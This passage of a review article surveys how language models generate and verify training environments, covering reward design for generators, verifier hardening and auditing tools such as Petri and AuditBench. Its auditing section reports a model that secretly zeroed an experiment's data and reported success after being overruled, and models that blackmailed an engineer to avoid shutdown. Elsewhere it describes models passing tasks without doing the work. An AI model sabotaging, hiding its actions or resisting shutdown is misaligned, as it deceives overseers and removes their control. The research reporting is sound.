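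The strongest solvers did not write the hardest environments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest as solvers, but neither placed above fourth for difficulty or above seventh for hint lift. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B took the top three places for difficulty, and ranked third, seventh and fourth as solvers. The strongest models tended to write hints that stated a mechanism and left the player to work out the consequences, while weaker models named the trap and the move to make. With hints from the top group of models, the weakest solvers lost 17.7 per cent of the instances they had won without hints, compared with at most 7.7 per cent with other hints.

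The rankings of authors are less certain than you would expect from the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues treat changes of less than about five points as noise, because each author's rate is based on 360 episodes. But those episodes share just ten environments, so one unusually hard or faulty environment can shift an author's score considerably.

### Which author taught the most

Jin and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B on environments written by four of the models, including Qwen itself. Each copy trained with GRPO on 200 new environments from one model, without hints and with four attempts per environment. The team compared each copy with the original on five benchmarks covering mathematics, tool use, coding and reasoning.

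| Author of the training environments | Qwen's hint lift in the duel | Average gain on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (itself) | 10.0 | +1.3 |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | +0.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest environments of all nine models, but Qwen gained the least from them. Qwen's gains follow the order of the hint lifts measured on Qwen, but not the order of the lifts averaged over all nine solvers. By that average, GPT-5.6 Sol's hints were the least useful of the four authors', yet its environments produced the largest gain.

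This is an interesting lead, but four authors are too few to establish a rule. Two of the hint lifts are tied, so 2 of the 24 possible orderings of the gains would have matched, which gives a one-in-twelve chance of a match by luck. Each hint lift comes from about 40 pairs of attempts, so one attempt changes it by 2.5 points, and the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is five attempts. The team reports one trained copy per author, and a repeat could easily reverse the order of authors whose gains differ by 0.2 points. Reassuringly, the order stays the same without the AIME mathematics contests, where GPT-5.6 Sol's environments had their largest effect.

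### Making existing environments harder

A model can modify environments that already work instead of writing new ones from scratch. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, did this at Tencent for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They collected 47,678 environments from public sites and kept 127. Each of these had a working reference solution, passed a quality review, and was hard enough that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at most four of eight attempts. The team then generated more environments, applying the same filters, to reach 500 starting points.

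To make an environment harder, a model first writes out the expected solution as a series of situations, each paired with the skill it requires. It then adds steps or substitutes a less familiar situation or a rarer skill. A reviewer model has to approve the plan before another model changes the environment. The new version must pass three checks: the reference solution succeeds, an empty solution fails, and a reviewer finds no violations of a list of quality criteria. During development, people inspected the accepted environments and added a criterion for each fault the reviewer had missed. The process can repeat for 15 generations.

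After training on these environments, Qwen3.6-27B scored 71.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, a gain of 14.4 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 64.9 per cent, a gain of 18.0 points. The team ran the benchmark every ten training steps and reported the best result, so it was not strictly a held-out test, and the gains are probably somewhat inflated. The comparison with other methods is fairer because it uses their best results too. With a method that builds new environments around the learner's own failures, the two models scored 62.9 and 55.1 per cent. With another that merges several hard tasks into one, they scored 60.0 and 52.8 per cent.

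The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2026) describes its pipeline in its report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It trains the model to construct tasks, rewarding difficulty and correctness. For coding tasks, the pipeline starts from real coding sessions or popular public projects. One agent chooses a starting point and decides what a solution must achieve. Another sets up the software, writes the tests and deletes any traces of the solution. Several more attempt the task. An inspector then reads the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, mismatches between the tests and the instructions, and opportunities to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also re-audits tasks whenever a new training run produces attempts at them.

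DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the gains from this stage of training to better data and environments, since it left the training method unchanged. It also says that the model's ability to construct tasks "remains far from perfect". The model's results in the duel fit this account. It was trained to write tasks that were hard and correct, and its environments were hard, but a task can be both without teaching another model much.

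### What makes an environment invalid

The most obvious fault in a generated environment is an impossible task. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites generated by a language model to train web agents. It found an average of 12.4 defects per site, including broken links, placeholder text, missing buttons, and details that changed from page to page. Only 48.6 per cent of the tasks were feasible. Automated checks and repairs raised this to 94.8 per cent. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, an impossible task mainly wastes computing time, because every attempt fails and gives GRPO no training signal. It can also mislead anyone who uses failure rates to measure difficulty, because it looks the same as a very hard task.

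An environment with a reachable goal can still be invalid. After the duel, Jin and colleagues looked for instances on which all nine models had failed, either with the hint or without it. They found three among 360 combinations of environment and seed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol examined the code and the attempts, and each proposed a winning series of actions. The team replayed these and confirmed that all three instances could be won, but both models judged all three invalid, and a person who reviewed them separately agreed. One instance came from an environment by Qwen3.8-27B, in which players had to plan deliveries around deadlines that they could see only after delivering. The other two came from an environment by Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the stated rule for temperature changes didn't match the code.

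These faulty instances came close to the pattern authors were aiming for. Without the hint, no model solved any of them. With it, eight of nine models solved the Qwen instance and four of nine solved each of the Gemini ones. An author can get this result by designing a subtle puzzle with a helpful hint, or by leaving out a rule that players need. The planning instructions forbid unknowable secrets, but nobody can tell from the scores which of the two an author did. Qwen and Gemini were also among the top three authors for difficulty. Jin and colleagues removed only the three instances and kept the other seeds of the same environments, although the faults they describe seem to lie in the rules that all the seeds share. They had no reason to examine an instance if at least one model happened to win it in each condition, so three is the minimum number of faulty instances.

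Other faults teach the model the wrong thing. Training rewards wrong answers if the answer key is wrong, looking up the solution if it is still in a file or in the project's history, and bad work if the verifier accepts it. Environments written by people have these problems too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 267 tasks from published agent benchmarks and discarded 45 with confirmed faults. Five had answer keys that conflicted with the rules on default values, and 35 counted skipped tests as passed.

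### Why authors miss their own mistakes

Yin and colleagues used the remaining 222 tasks to measure how well models write verifiers. Each of 19 models received a task's instructions and environment and wrote a program to judge any proposed solution. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including reference solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. Depending on the model that wrote them, the verifiers rejected 79 to 96 per cent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 per cent of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but its verifiers still rejected about a third of valid solutions.

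In the records of nine models that the team analysed in detail, verifiers that rejected everything produced 88 to 96 per cent of these wrongful rejections. Such verifiers are easy to catch by running one known solution, a check that Tencent's pipeline requires. A verifier that accepts some correct solutions and rejects others is harder to catch and does more damage. Suppose four of eight attempts fix a bug correctly, two in the file that the author had in mind and two in another file. If the verifier accepts only repairs in the expected file, GRPO gives the other two correct repairs the same negative advantage as the four failures, and the learner becomes less likely to repeat those repairs.

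The models had usually tried to test their verifiers. In one case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier to judge repairs to Django, a widely used web framework. The verifier prohibited changes to some files that a valid repair could edit, but the model's own test repair changed a different file, so the verifier passed the test. Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. The same mistaken assumption about what a solution looks like shapes both the verifier and the examples used to test it, so the two agree. Adding more examples based on that assumption doesn't help, and neither does adding examples of bad work, because a verifier can reject a bad repair for an irrelevant reason and still appear correct. In other cases, the model submitted a verifier that had never accepted a correct solution in testing.

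The team picked these cases to explain known failures, so they show how the mistakes happen but not how often. A broader comparison suggests that more reasoning effort does not fix the problem. When GPT-6 Astra wrote verifiers at high instead of low reasoning effort, its overall score rose by 0.5 points in one software setup and fell by 1.3 in another.

A fresh session doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Environment Duels*, the models that wrote the environments reviewed them without the earlier conversation, but each reviewer was still the same model as the writer, with the same habits of reading instructions and imagining solutions. The two environments with hidden or false rules had passed this review. The later auditors did better, but independence may not be the only reason, because they also had the solvers' failed attempts and knew that something might be wrong.

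The survey by Li, Jin and colleagues describes correctness checks as well established, and says researchers have paid less attention to whether environments are diverse, suitably complex and realistic. Checks for crashes and broken links are well established, but these results suggest that judging arbitrary solutions correctly is still an open problem.

### Repairing the verifier

Existing verifiers also need repair. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 (16 per cent) without seeing the verifiers' code. Other language models judged whether each pass was genuine, and the researchers found no false alarms in the 49 environments they checked by hand.

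Their repair method uses three agents. One looks for a way to pass without solving the task, another changes the verifier to block it, and a third attempts the task honestly. The system keeps a change only if the honest attempt still passes, and then the search starts again. On *KernelBench*, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, the repairs cut the success rate of previously reported tricks from 62 per cent to zero. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where the verifiers have less in common, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 per cent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) extends the approach and also accepts repairs only after validation.

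The honest solver is meant to prevent the overstrictness that Yin and colleagues found, but it has to try realistic alternative solutions. On *KernelBench*, Zhong and colleagues saved money by testing each repair against a fixed reference solution. The repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the tricks, and the check missed this error because the reference solution didn't use that method.

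Using different models for these jobs should reduce shared blind spots, but it is unlikely to remove them. In *Environment Duels*, eight of the nine models that wrote environments independently built puzzles around parity (whether a count is odd or even) without being asked to. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, which come from different developers, separately wrote games about a faulty coolant loop with unreliable instruments. If models from different companies tend to write the same puzzles, they may also miss the same solutions.

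## How does a generator find tasks that teach?

An environment can pass every correctness check and still be useless for training. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that most existing reinforcement-learning methods for language models, including GRPO, learn nothing from questions that the model always fails or always solves. A generator therefore needs a reward for tasks between those extremes. Rewarding it whenever the learner fails doesn't work, because impossible tasks are the surest way to earn that reward.

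In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to add forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The generator received more reward when the robot did worse. They gradually raised a cap on the forces, and once the generator could match the robot's full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. Random generation avoids this problem, but it doesn't adapt to the learner, and randomly placed blocks rarely form anything like a maze.

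### Regret

The alternative that Dennis and colleagues proposed, PAIRED, adds a second agent called the antagonist. The learner and the antagonist attempt the same environment, and the generator earns the gap between them:

generator's reward = antagonist's score − learner's score

This gap is an estimate of *regret*, the difference between the best result available and the result obtained. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that an unsolvable level has a maximum regret of 0. In a maze with no way out, for example, both agents score zero, so the generator gets no reward. Hint lift, the measure used in *Environment Duels*, has the same form but uses a hint in place of the second agent.

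Regret also favours the easier tasks among those the learner fails. Suppose agents lose points for every step, so the antagonist scores 0.9 on a short maze and 0.6 on a long one, while the learner fails both. The generator earns more from the short maze. When the learner masters it, the gap between the two agents' scores closes, and the generator must find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner minimises its worst-case regret if it can't improve against the generator and antagonist, and they can't jointly improve against it. If success and failure are far enough apart in score, and some strategy succeeds wherever success is possible, a learner that minimises worst-case regret will also succeed wherever success is possible. The proof describes the end point of training, and they acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach it.

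PAIRED did best on the hardest tests. Dennis and colleagues tested each method on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per maze. PAIRED's learners solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts and one called Maze in 18 per cent. Learners trained against a generator that was rewarded when they failed solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of attempts and never solved Maze. Those trained on random layouts solved neither. On simple layouts, training on random layouts worked about as well as PAIRED.

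PAIRED's weak point is the antagonist. True regret compares the learner with the best possible agent, but PAIRED compares it with the antagonist, which is still learning too, so *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) calls the result relative regret. If the antagonist can't solve a task, the generator gets no reward for it, even if the task is solvable and would have been good practice. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that once the antagonist stops improving, the generator can't keep training the learner.

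The generator can also widen the gap by treating the two agents differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a generator that appeared to tell them apart, applying stronger forces to the learner and making the task easier for the antagonist. This raised the estimated regret even though the learner had not fallen short of what it could achieve. This is a risk when the generator acts while the agents are moving, but it is harder to do with a maze that is finished before either agent enters.

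### A population of environments

A year before PAIRED, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generated environments without rewarding the generator. POET makes random changes to existing environments and filters the results. The environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker.

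POET starts with flat ground. When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course with small changes, such as wider gaps. It tests an agent on each copy and keeps only copies where the score is between 50 and 300, giving priority to those least like earlier courses. A score of 230 at the end of the course counts as solving it. POET holds 20 courses at a time and removes the oldest to make room. The limits of 50 and 300 suit this walker, and someone would have to choose new ones for another kind of task. A course that meets the lower limit may still be impossible to finish, because agents score points for distance and one could reach 50 before stopping at a gap that no agent could cross.

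POET also regularly tries agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's current agent if another does better. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each run succeeded. Without transfers, POET never solved a course in the hardest of three categories.

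Agents trained from scratch directly on the courses that POET had solved did much worse. They scored at most 39.6 on five of these courses, usually because they learned to stop before a difficult obstacle instead of risking the 100-point penalty for a fall. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on sequences of courses that became steadily more like the target, with the same budget that POET had used. These agents often solved targets in the easiest category but fell well short on harder ones.

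These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. They show that it can solve courses direct training can't, but not how it would do on courses someone else had chosen, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to reach a particular target. It also took a lot of computation. Each run used 256 processor cores for about ten days to train networks with fewer than 3,000 weights, so maintaining 20 separate language models this way would take far more.

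### Learnability

Systems that train language models usually have a single learner, and many estimate a task's value from how often that learner succeeds. If the success rate is p, a common measure of *learnability* is p(1 − p).

The formula comes from the size of the training signal. Suppose each attempt changes the weights in proportion to its reward minus the average reward, p. A success, with probability p, gives a difference of 1 − p, and a failure gives −p. The average squared difference is:

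p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. *GenEnv* proves that the average squared size of the learner's updates is proportional to this product, within constant factors, if successes and failures have broadly similar effects on the weights.

The argument is weaker for GRPO, which *GenEnv* uses. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average squared advantage is 1 in any group that contains both a success and a failure. Only the chance of getting such a group depends on p. With eight attempts, that chance is 99 per cent at p = 0.5 and 57 per cent at p = 0.1 or 0.9. Medium difficulty is still better, but by a factor of less than two instead of nearly three.

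Neither of the two main systems pays exactly p(1 − p). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use the learner's measured success rate, p̂:

generator's reward = 0 if p̂ is 0 or 1, otherwise 1 − p̂

*GenEnv* pays most when the measured rate is one half, and a constant β sets how quickly the reward falls away on either side:

generator's reward = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

| Generator's reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
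|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Zhao and colleagues, if the measured rate equals p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, on average over eight attempts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| *GenEnv*, if the measured rate equals p and β = 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Zhao and colleagues say that their reward favours moderately difficult tasks, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the learner almost never solves. Sampling only a few attempts weakens this preference, because a task with a true success rate of 0.1 often produces no successes in eight attempts and then gets no reward. If p is the true success rate and n is the number of attempts, the expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p, which peaks at a success rate of about 26 per cent for eight attempts and simplifies to p(1 − p) for two.

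The same expression connects learnability to regret. To reduce noise, PAIRED scores the antagonist by its best attempt and the learner by its average. If the antagonist were a copy of the learner and each attempt either passed or failed, the learner's average would be p, and the antagonist would succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected gap, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p, equals the expected reward in *Absolute Zero*. In effect, a learnability reward compares the learner with its own best attempt, so the system doesn't need a second agent.

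These formulas can still reward useless tasks. Suppose a generator asks whether the cryptographic hash of a word, a number with no visible pattern, is odd or even. A program can check the answer, but a learner that can't compute the hash will be right about half the time however long it practises. All of the formulas would keep rewarding such questions because none of them measures whether the learner improves.

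### Two systems that pay for medium difficulty

In *Absolute Zero*, one language model is both generator and learner. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. If the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, for example, the input 3, 1, 3 gives the output 1, 3. The learner may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from a description and some examples. For the first two kinds of task, the generator writes a program and an input. For the third, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The system runs the program in Python to get the outputs, so the generator never writes an answer key. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

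This loop began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter coding model, trained only on coding tasks that it wrote itself, raised its average from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six maths benchmarks. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best competing model of that size, which had trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

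These gains look larger because they start from a base model, which has had little training in answering questions. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 39.8 to about 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 scored by the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from training on an existing set of maths problems.

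*GenEnv* uses two models, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator creates tasks in tool use, planning and household chores, and the learner attempts them. The generator updates only on batches where the learner's measured success rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that band, the reward varies only from exp(−0.01β) to 1, so the filter probably matters more than the reward formula unless β is very large. The learner succeeded on 13.8 per cent of generated tasks at the start of training, and its success rate later settled mostly inside the band.

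Measuring success rates this precisely takes many attempts. *GenEnv* proves that the generator's reward will rank two types of task correctly if the learner attempts each often enough. If one type's success rate is 0.2 further from the target than the other's, the proof requires almost 500 attempts at each to keep the chance of a wrong ranking below 5 per cent. This bound is cautious, and fewer attempts would often be enough, but the proof does not guarantee a reliable ranking from only a handful.

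The trained learner's average on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6, against 48.8 for an untrained model ten times its size. Most of the gain came from household tasks (14.2 to 54.5, scored one step at a time) and one test of calling software functions (7.0 to 41.8). Travel planning rose only from 14.3 to 16.6. The learner also trained on an ordinary dataset, so these totals don't isolate the generator's effect. A comparison on the function-calling benchmark isolates it better. The full system scored 0.458, which was 12.3 per cent better than a version whose generator wrote new tasks but was never trained. Using a fixed set of data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.3 times as large as the original training set, gave a score of 0.438. Targeting difficulty seems to have helped on that benchmark, but by much less than the overall gains.

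### Paying for measured progress

*All Life is Problem Creation* takes a more direct approach by training the learner on generated tasks and rewarding the generator for the learner's improvement on a target task. The generator also receives information about the learner's behavior in a few diagnostic environments, so it can adapt its tasks to the learner's current weaknesses. In maze experiments, the generated environments differed from the target mazes, yet the learner improved faster by training on them than by training on the target mazes themselves.

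Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, applied this idea to maths problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times out of 128. Direct training on such problems provides almost no signal. A second copy of the model therefore wrote sets of 64 easier problems, with answers, and earned:

generator's reward = learner's accuracy on hard problems after training on the set − its accuracy before

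The generator had no access to the hard problems. At each step it wrote four sets of tasks. The system trained four copies of the learner on each set for ten updates, tested the copies on 64 hard problems and averaged the results. It then reset the copies to their starting weights. When the average reward over three steps exceeded 0.01, the system adopted one of the improved copies as the new starting point, so later sets had to improve the learner further.

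To compare rewards, Sundaram and colleagues trained another generator with a learnability reward, equal to 1 − p̂, or zero if the learner never succeeded. They took 128 problems from each generator and trained new learners on them together with the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of unseen hard problems that the learners solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Extra training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
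|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| From a generator paid for learnability | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| From a generator paid for progress | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 or 11.1 |
| Real problems from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

On OlympiadBench, which played no part in any reward, the generator rewarded for progress on MATH did no better than the one rewarded for learnability, while the one rewarded for progress on HARP did two points better. The advantage of rewarding progress was largest on the MATH test, when the reward also measured progress on MATH problems.

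Generators rewarded for learnability produced less varied problems than those rewarded for progress. A measure that estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 problems gave 34.9 for the untrained generator, 32.0 and 34.7 for the generators rewarded for progress, and 10.8 for those rewarded for learnability. The progress reward was more successful even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 36.5 per cent of the answers from its generators to be correct, compared with 55.5 per cent for learnability. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a learner stuck on hard problems, coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers.

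There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. First, only three generators were rewarded for learnability, and one failed badly on every dataset, which pulled down their average. The results on MATH also overlap widely. Second, the test put the learnability reward at a disadvantage it doesn't have in *Absolute Zero*, where Python supplies the answers. In the test, the success rate measured only how often the learner agreed with the generator's own answer, which was often wrong.

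Measuring progress takes a lot of computation. A learnability reward requires only attempts at each task, but here every step of the generator's training required 16 short training runs for the learner. A full run took 32 high-end graphics processors 48 to 60 hours, for a model that is small by current standards. The rewards were still small, since an average of 0.01 is less than one extra problem solved out of 64. But more computing power alone didn't bring direct training on MATH level with this method. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem raised the result of direct training from 9.6 to only 12.4.

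This reward also depends on the target set, a collection of hard problems with reliable answers that someone has to supply. The generator gets no reward for teaching skills those problems don't test. For MATH, Sundaram and colleagues used 359 problems as the target set and kept another 360 for the final test. A larger and more varied target set would reduce the risk that the generator learns to teach quirks of a few hundred questions, but would take more work to collect.

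Even with a good target set, designers must still decide how to measure learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains AI tutors on a student's learning gain and finds that whether this reward favours teaching over telling depends on how the gain is measured. If the test repeats a question from the lesson, for example, a tutor can earn the reward by giving away the answer. Sundaram and colleagues avoided this by hiding the hard problems from the generator. In early trials, generators that saw example questions often copied them. *The Assistance Dilemma* also warns that a tutor trained with one frozen language model as its student may overfit to that model's particular mistakes.

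### Preparing for the worst case

Good practice for today's weakness can erase yesterday's skill, and none of these rewards pays for keeping old skills. *COvolve* addresses this by keeping every environment and every policy, which here means a Python program that controls the agent. It treats them as two sides of a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A language model writes a new policy for the latest environment, and the system measures how often each policy succeeds in each environment. It then chooses how often to use each policy so as to make the lowest average success rate in any environment as high as possible:

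best mix = argmax over q of min over j of Σᵢ qᵢmᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the share of episodes that use policy i, and mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j. Take two policies and two environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Policy B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the agent uses policy A for a share q of episodes and policy B for the rest, its expected success rate is 0.3 + 0.6q in environment 1 and 0.8 − 0.6q in environment 2. Raising q increases the first rate and lowers the second, so the guaranteed rate is highest when the two are equal. They are both 0.55 at q = 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Policy A alone guarantees only 0.2, and policy B alone only 0.3.

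The guarantee covers only environments already in the collection. Suppose the generator finds a new environment where policy A succeeds 10 per cent of the time and policy B 20 per cent. The mix succeeds in about 16 per cent of episodes, and no reweighting of the two policies can do better than 20. The generator is meant to find such environments, and the language model then has to write a better policy. The mix also picks a policy at random before each episode, whereas an agent that could recognise its environment and choose the policy accordingly would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time in the original two environments.

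*COvolve* compares the mix with simply keeping the newest policy, using GPT-5.2 to write both policies and environments. The mix did better across the accumulated environments, as expected, since the system had chosen the mix's weights on those same environments. Tests outside the collection are more informative. Both approaches succeeded every time on three standard maze tasks, but these were much easier than the generated ones, so they couldn't have revealed an advantage for the mix. On an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, the mix averaged 0.71 and the newest policy 0.62, though from only two runs of the whole process.

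The gradual build-up mattered. GPT-5.2 consistently failed when it tried to write policies directly for the hardest environment in each domain. But *COvolve* rewards its generator when the learner fails, so it depends on its solvability checks. People wrote these checks separately for each domain, and *COvolve* suggests regret as a more principled way to control difficulty.

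## How do diagnostic tools find failures to train on?

Diagnostic tools look for the reasons a learner fails, so that the next round of training can target them instead of just supplying more tasks of medium difficulty. A success rate measures how hard a task is for the learner, but it doesn't identify the learner's mistake. The learner can fail two different tasks for the same reason, or two similar tasks for different reasons.

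### What a usable diagnosis contains

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that has to refund an order to the original payment method. The order names a credit card, and the customer's profile lists both that card and a gift card. The agent calls the right refund tool but passes it the gift card.

To train on this failure, a loop has to identify which requests go wrong, in this case refunds for customers with several payment methods. It also has to identify what the failures have in common, which may be a broader tendency to pass the wrong details to the right tool. It has to measure what share of failures the error causes, since fixing an error behind a third of them helps more than fixing one behind a hundredth. Finally, it needs a test that reproduces the error and shows whether the training worked, such as a supply of invented customers with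 two cards each and a check on where the money went.

The shared cause is the hardest part to establish, because a transcript records what the model did but not what it would have done otherwise. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore test causes by experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. An investigator agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. It runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour. In one case, a model made a mistake in a random-number function, and the agent suspected that the function's parameter names had misled it, in which case renaming them should prevent the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat the agent's written explanations as ground truth, because many probably leave out important details or are partly wrong.

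### Auditors that invent scenarios

Alignment failures may not show up on any existing benchmark, so behavioural auditing tools have to create situations that might reveal them, then examine the results. Anthropic released one of these tools, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model receives a *seed instruction* that describes a situation to explore. The auditor plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other qualities.

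Varying a scenario can correct a first diagnosis. The Decoder reported that in Petri's early tests, models sometimes tried to report "misconduct" that was explicitly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. A developer who had seen only the models' reports of real wrongdoing might have concluded that they were weighing the harm, when they were probably responding to cues in the story.

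In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for new failures after Anthropic had made substantial progress on an older one, in which models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one new scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment and is overruled. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and then reported a successful run. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

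Twenty runs are enough to show that a failure recurs, but not to measure its rate well. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 11 out of 20 is about 34 to 74 per cent, and a model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still do so up to 16 per cent of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

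Petri is used to explore a model's behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one behaviour at a time, starting from a written description. A model expands the description, invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, and plays them through with the model under test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the *elicitation rate* is the share that scores at least 7. Every scenario is designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rate doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use, but it can be used to compare models or rounds of training.

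To check that the rate measures something real, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to behave in ten odd ways. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

### How much do auditors miss?

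Nobody knows all the faults of a real model, so researchers plant faults and count how many an auditor finds. In 2025 Anthropic tested three auditing agents this way. One, an investigator, can chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. It had to find the hidden goal of a model trained to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. A single investigator succeeded only 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Success relied mainly on the interpretability tools and the search of training data. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

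Another agent writes tests for a behaviour a researcher describes. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The remaining agent holds hundreds of probing conversations without being told what to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and further training not to admit to it. An investigator that could only talk to the models succeeded in about 37 per cent of runs. The best tools raised this above 50 per cent. They used another model to generate many varied prompts, ran them all, and gave the investigator the results, without reading the tested models' internal activity.

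Variety helps because some faults appear only in rare conditions. One model with a planted fault gave glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so an ordinary conversation didn't reveal the fault. The successful tool had the model write messages from imagined users. Because the model's training had included conversations with Anthropic staff, some of these users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. When the investigator sent those messages back to the model, it gave glowing feedback.

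Interpretability tools gave mixed results. On one group of models, the best of them beat plain conversation for 8 of 14 behaviours, and raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent. But investigators often failed to use good evidence. They tried a productive tool only a few times, followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and took it for an incidental habit. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked an agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a behaviour, and none of three interpretability tools improved on reading the transcript. Most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and were visible in the text. These results suggest that reading a model's internal activity helps most when the fault doesn't show in its conversations.

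The scoring in *AuditBench* is also generous for a tool meant to guide training. An investigator may submit up to ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. If a loop trained on all ten, most of that training could target faults the model doesn't have.

### From missing skills to practice

For capability failures, a benchmark already records which attempts failed. TRACE begins with such a record. A model reads the attempts and draws up a list of skills, then labels each skill in each attempt as present, lacking or not needed. Two numbers decide whether a skill is worth training:

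- gap = share of failed attempts that lacked the skill − share of successful attempts that lacked it, counting only attempts that needed it
- coverage = failed attempts that lacked the skill ÷ all failed attempts

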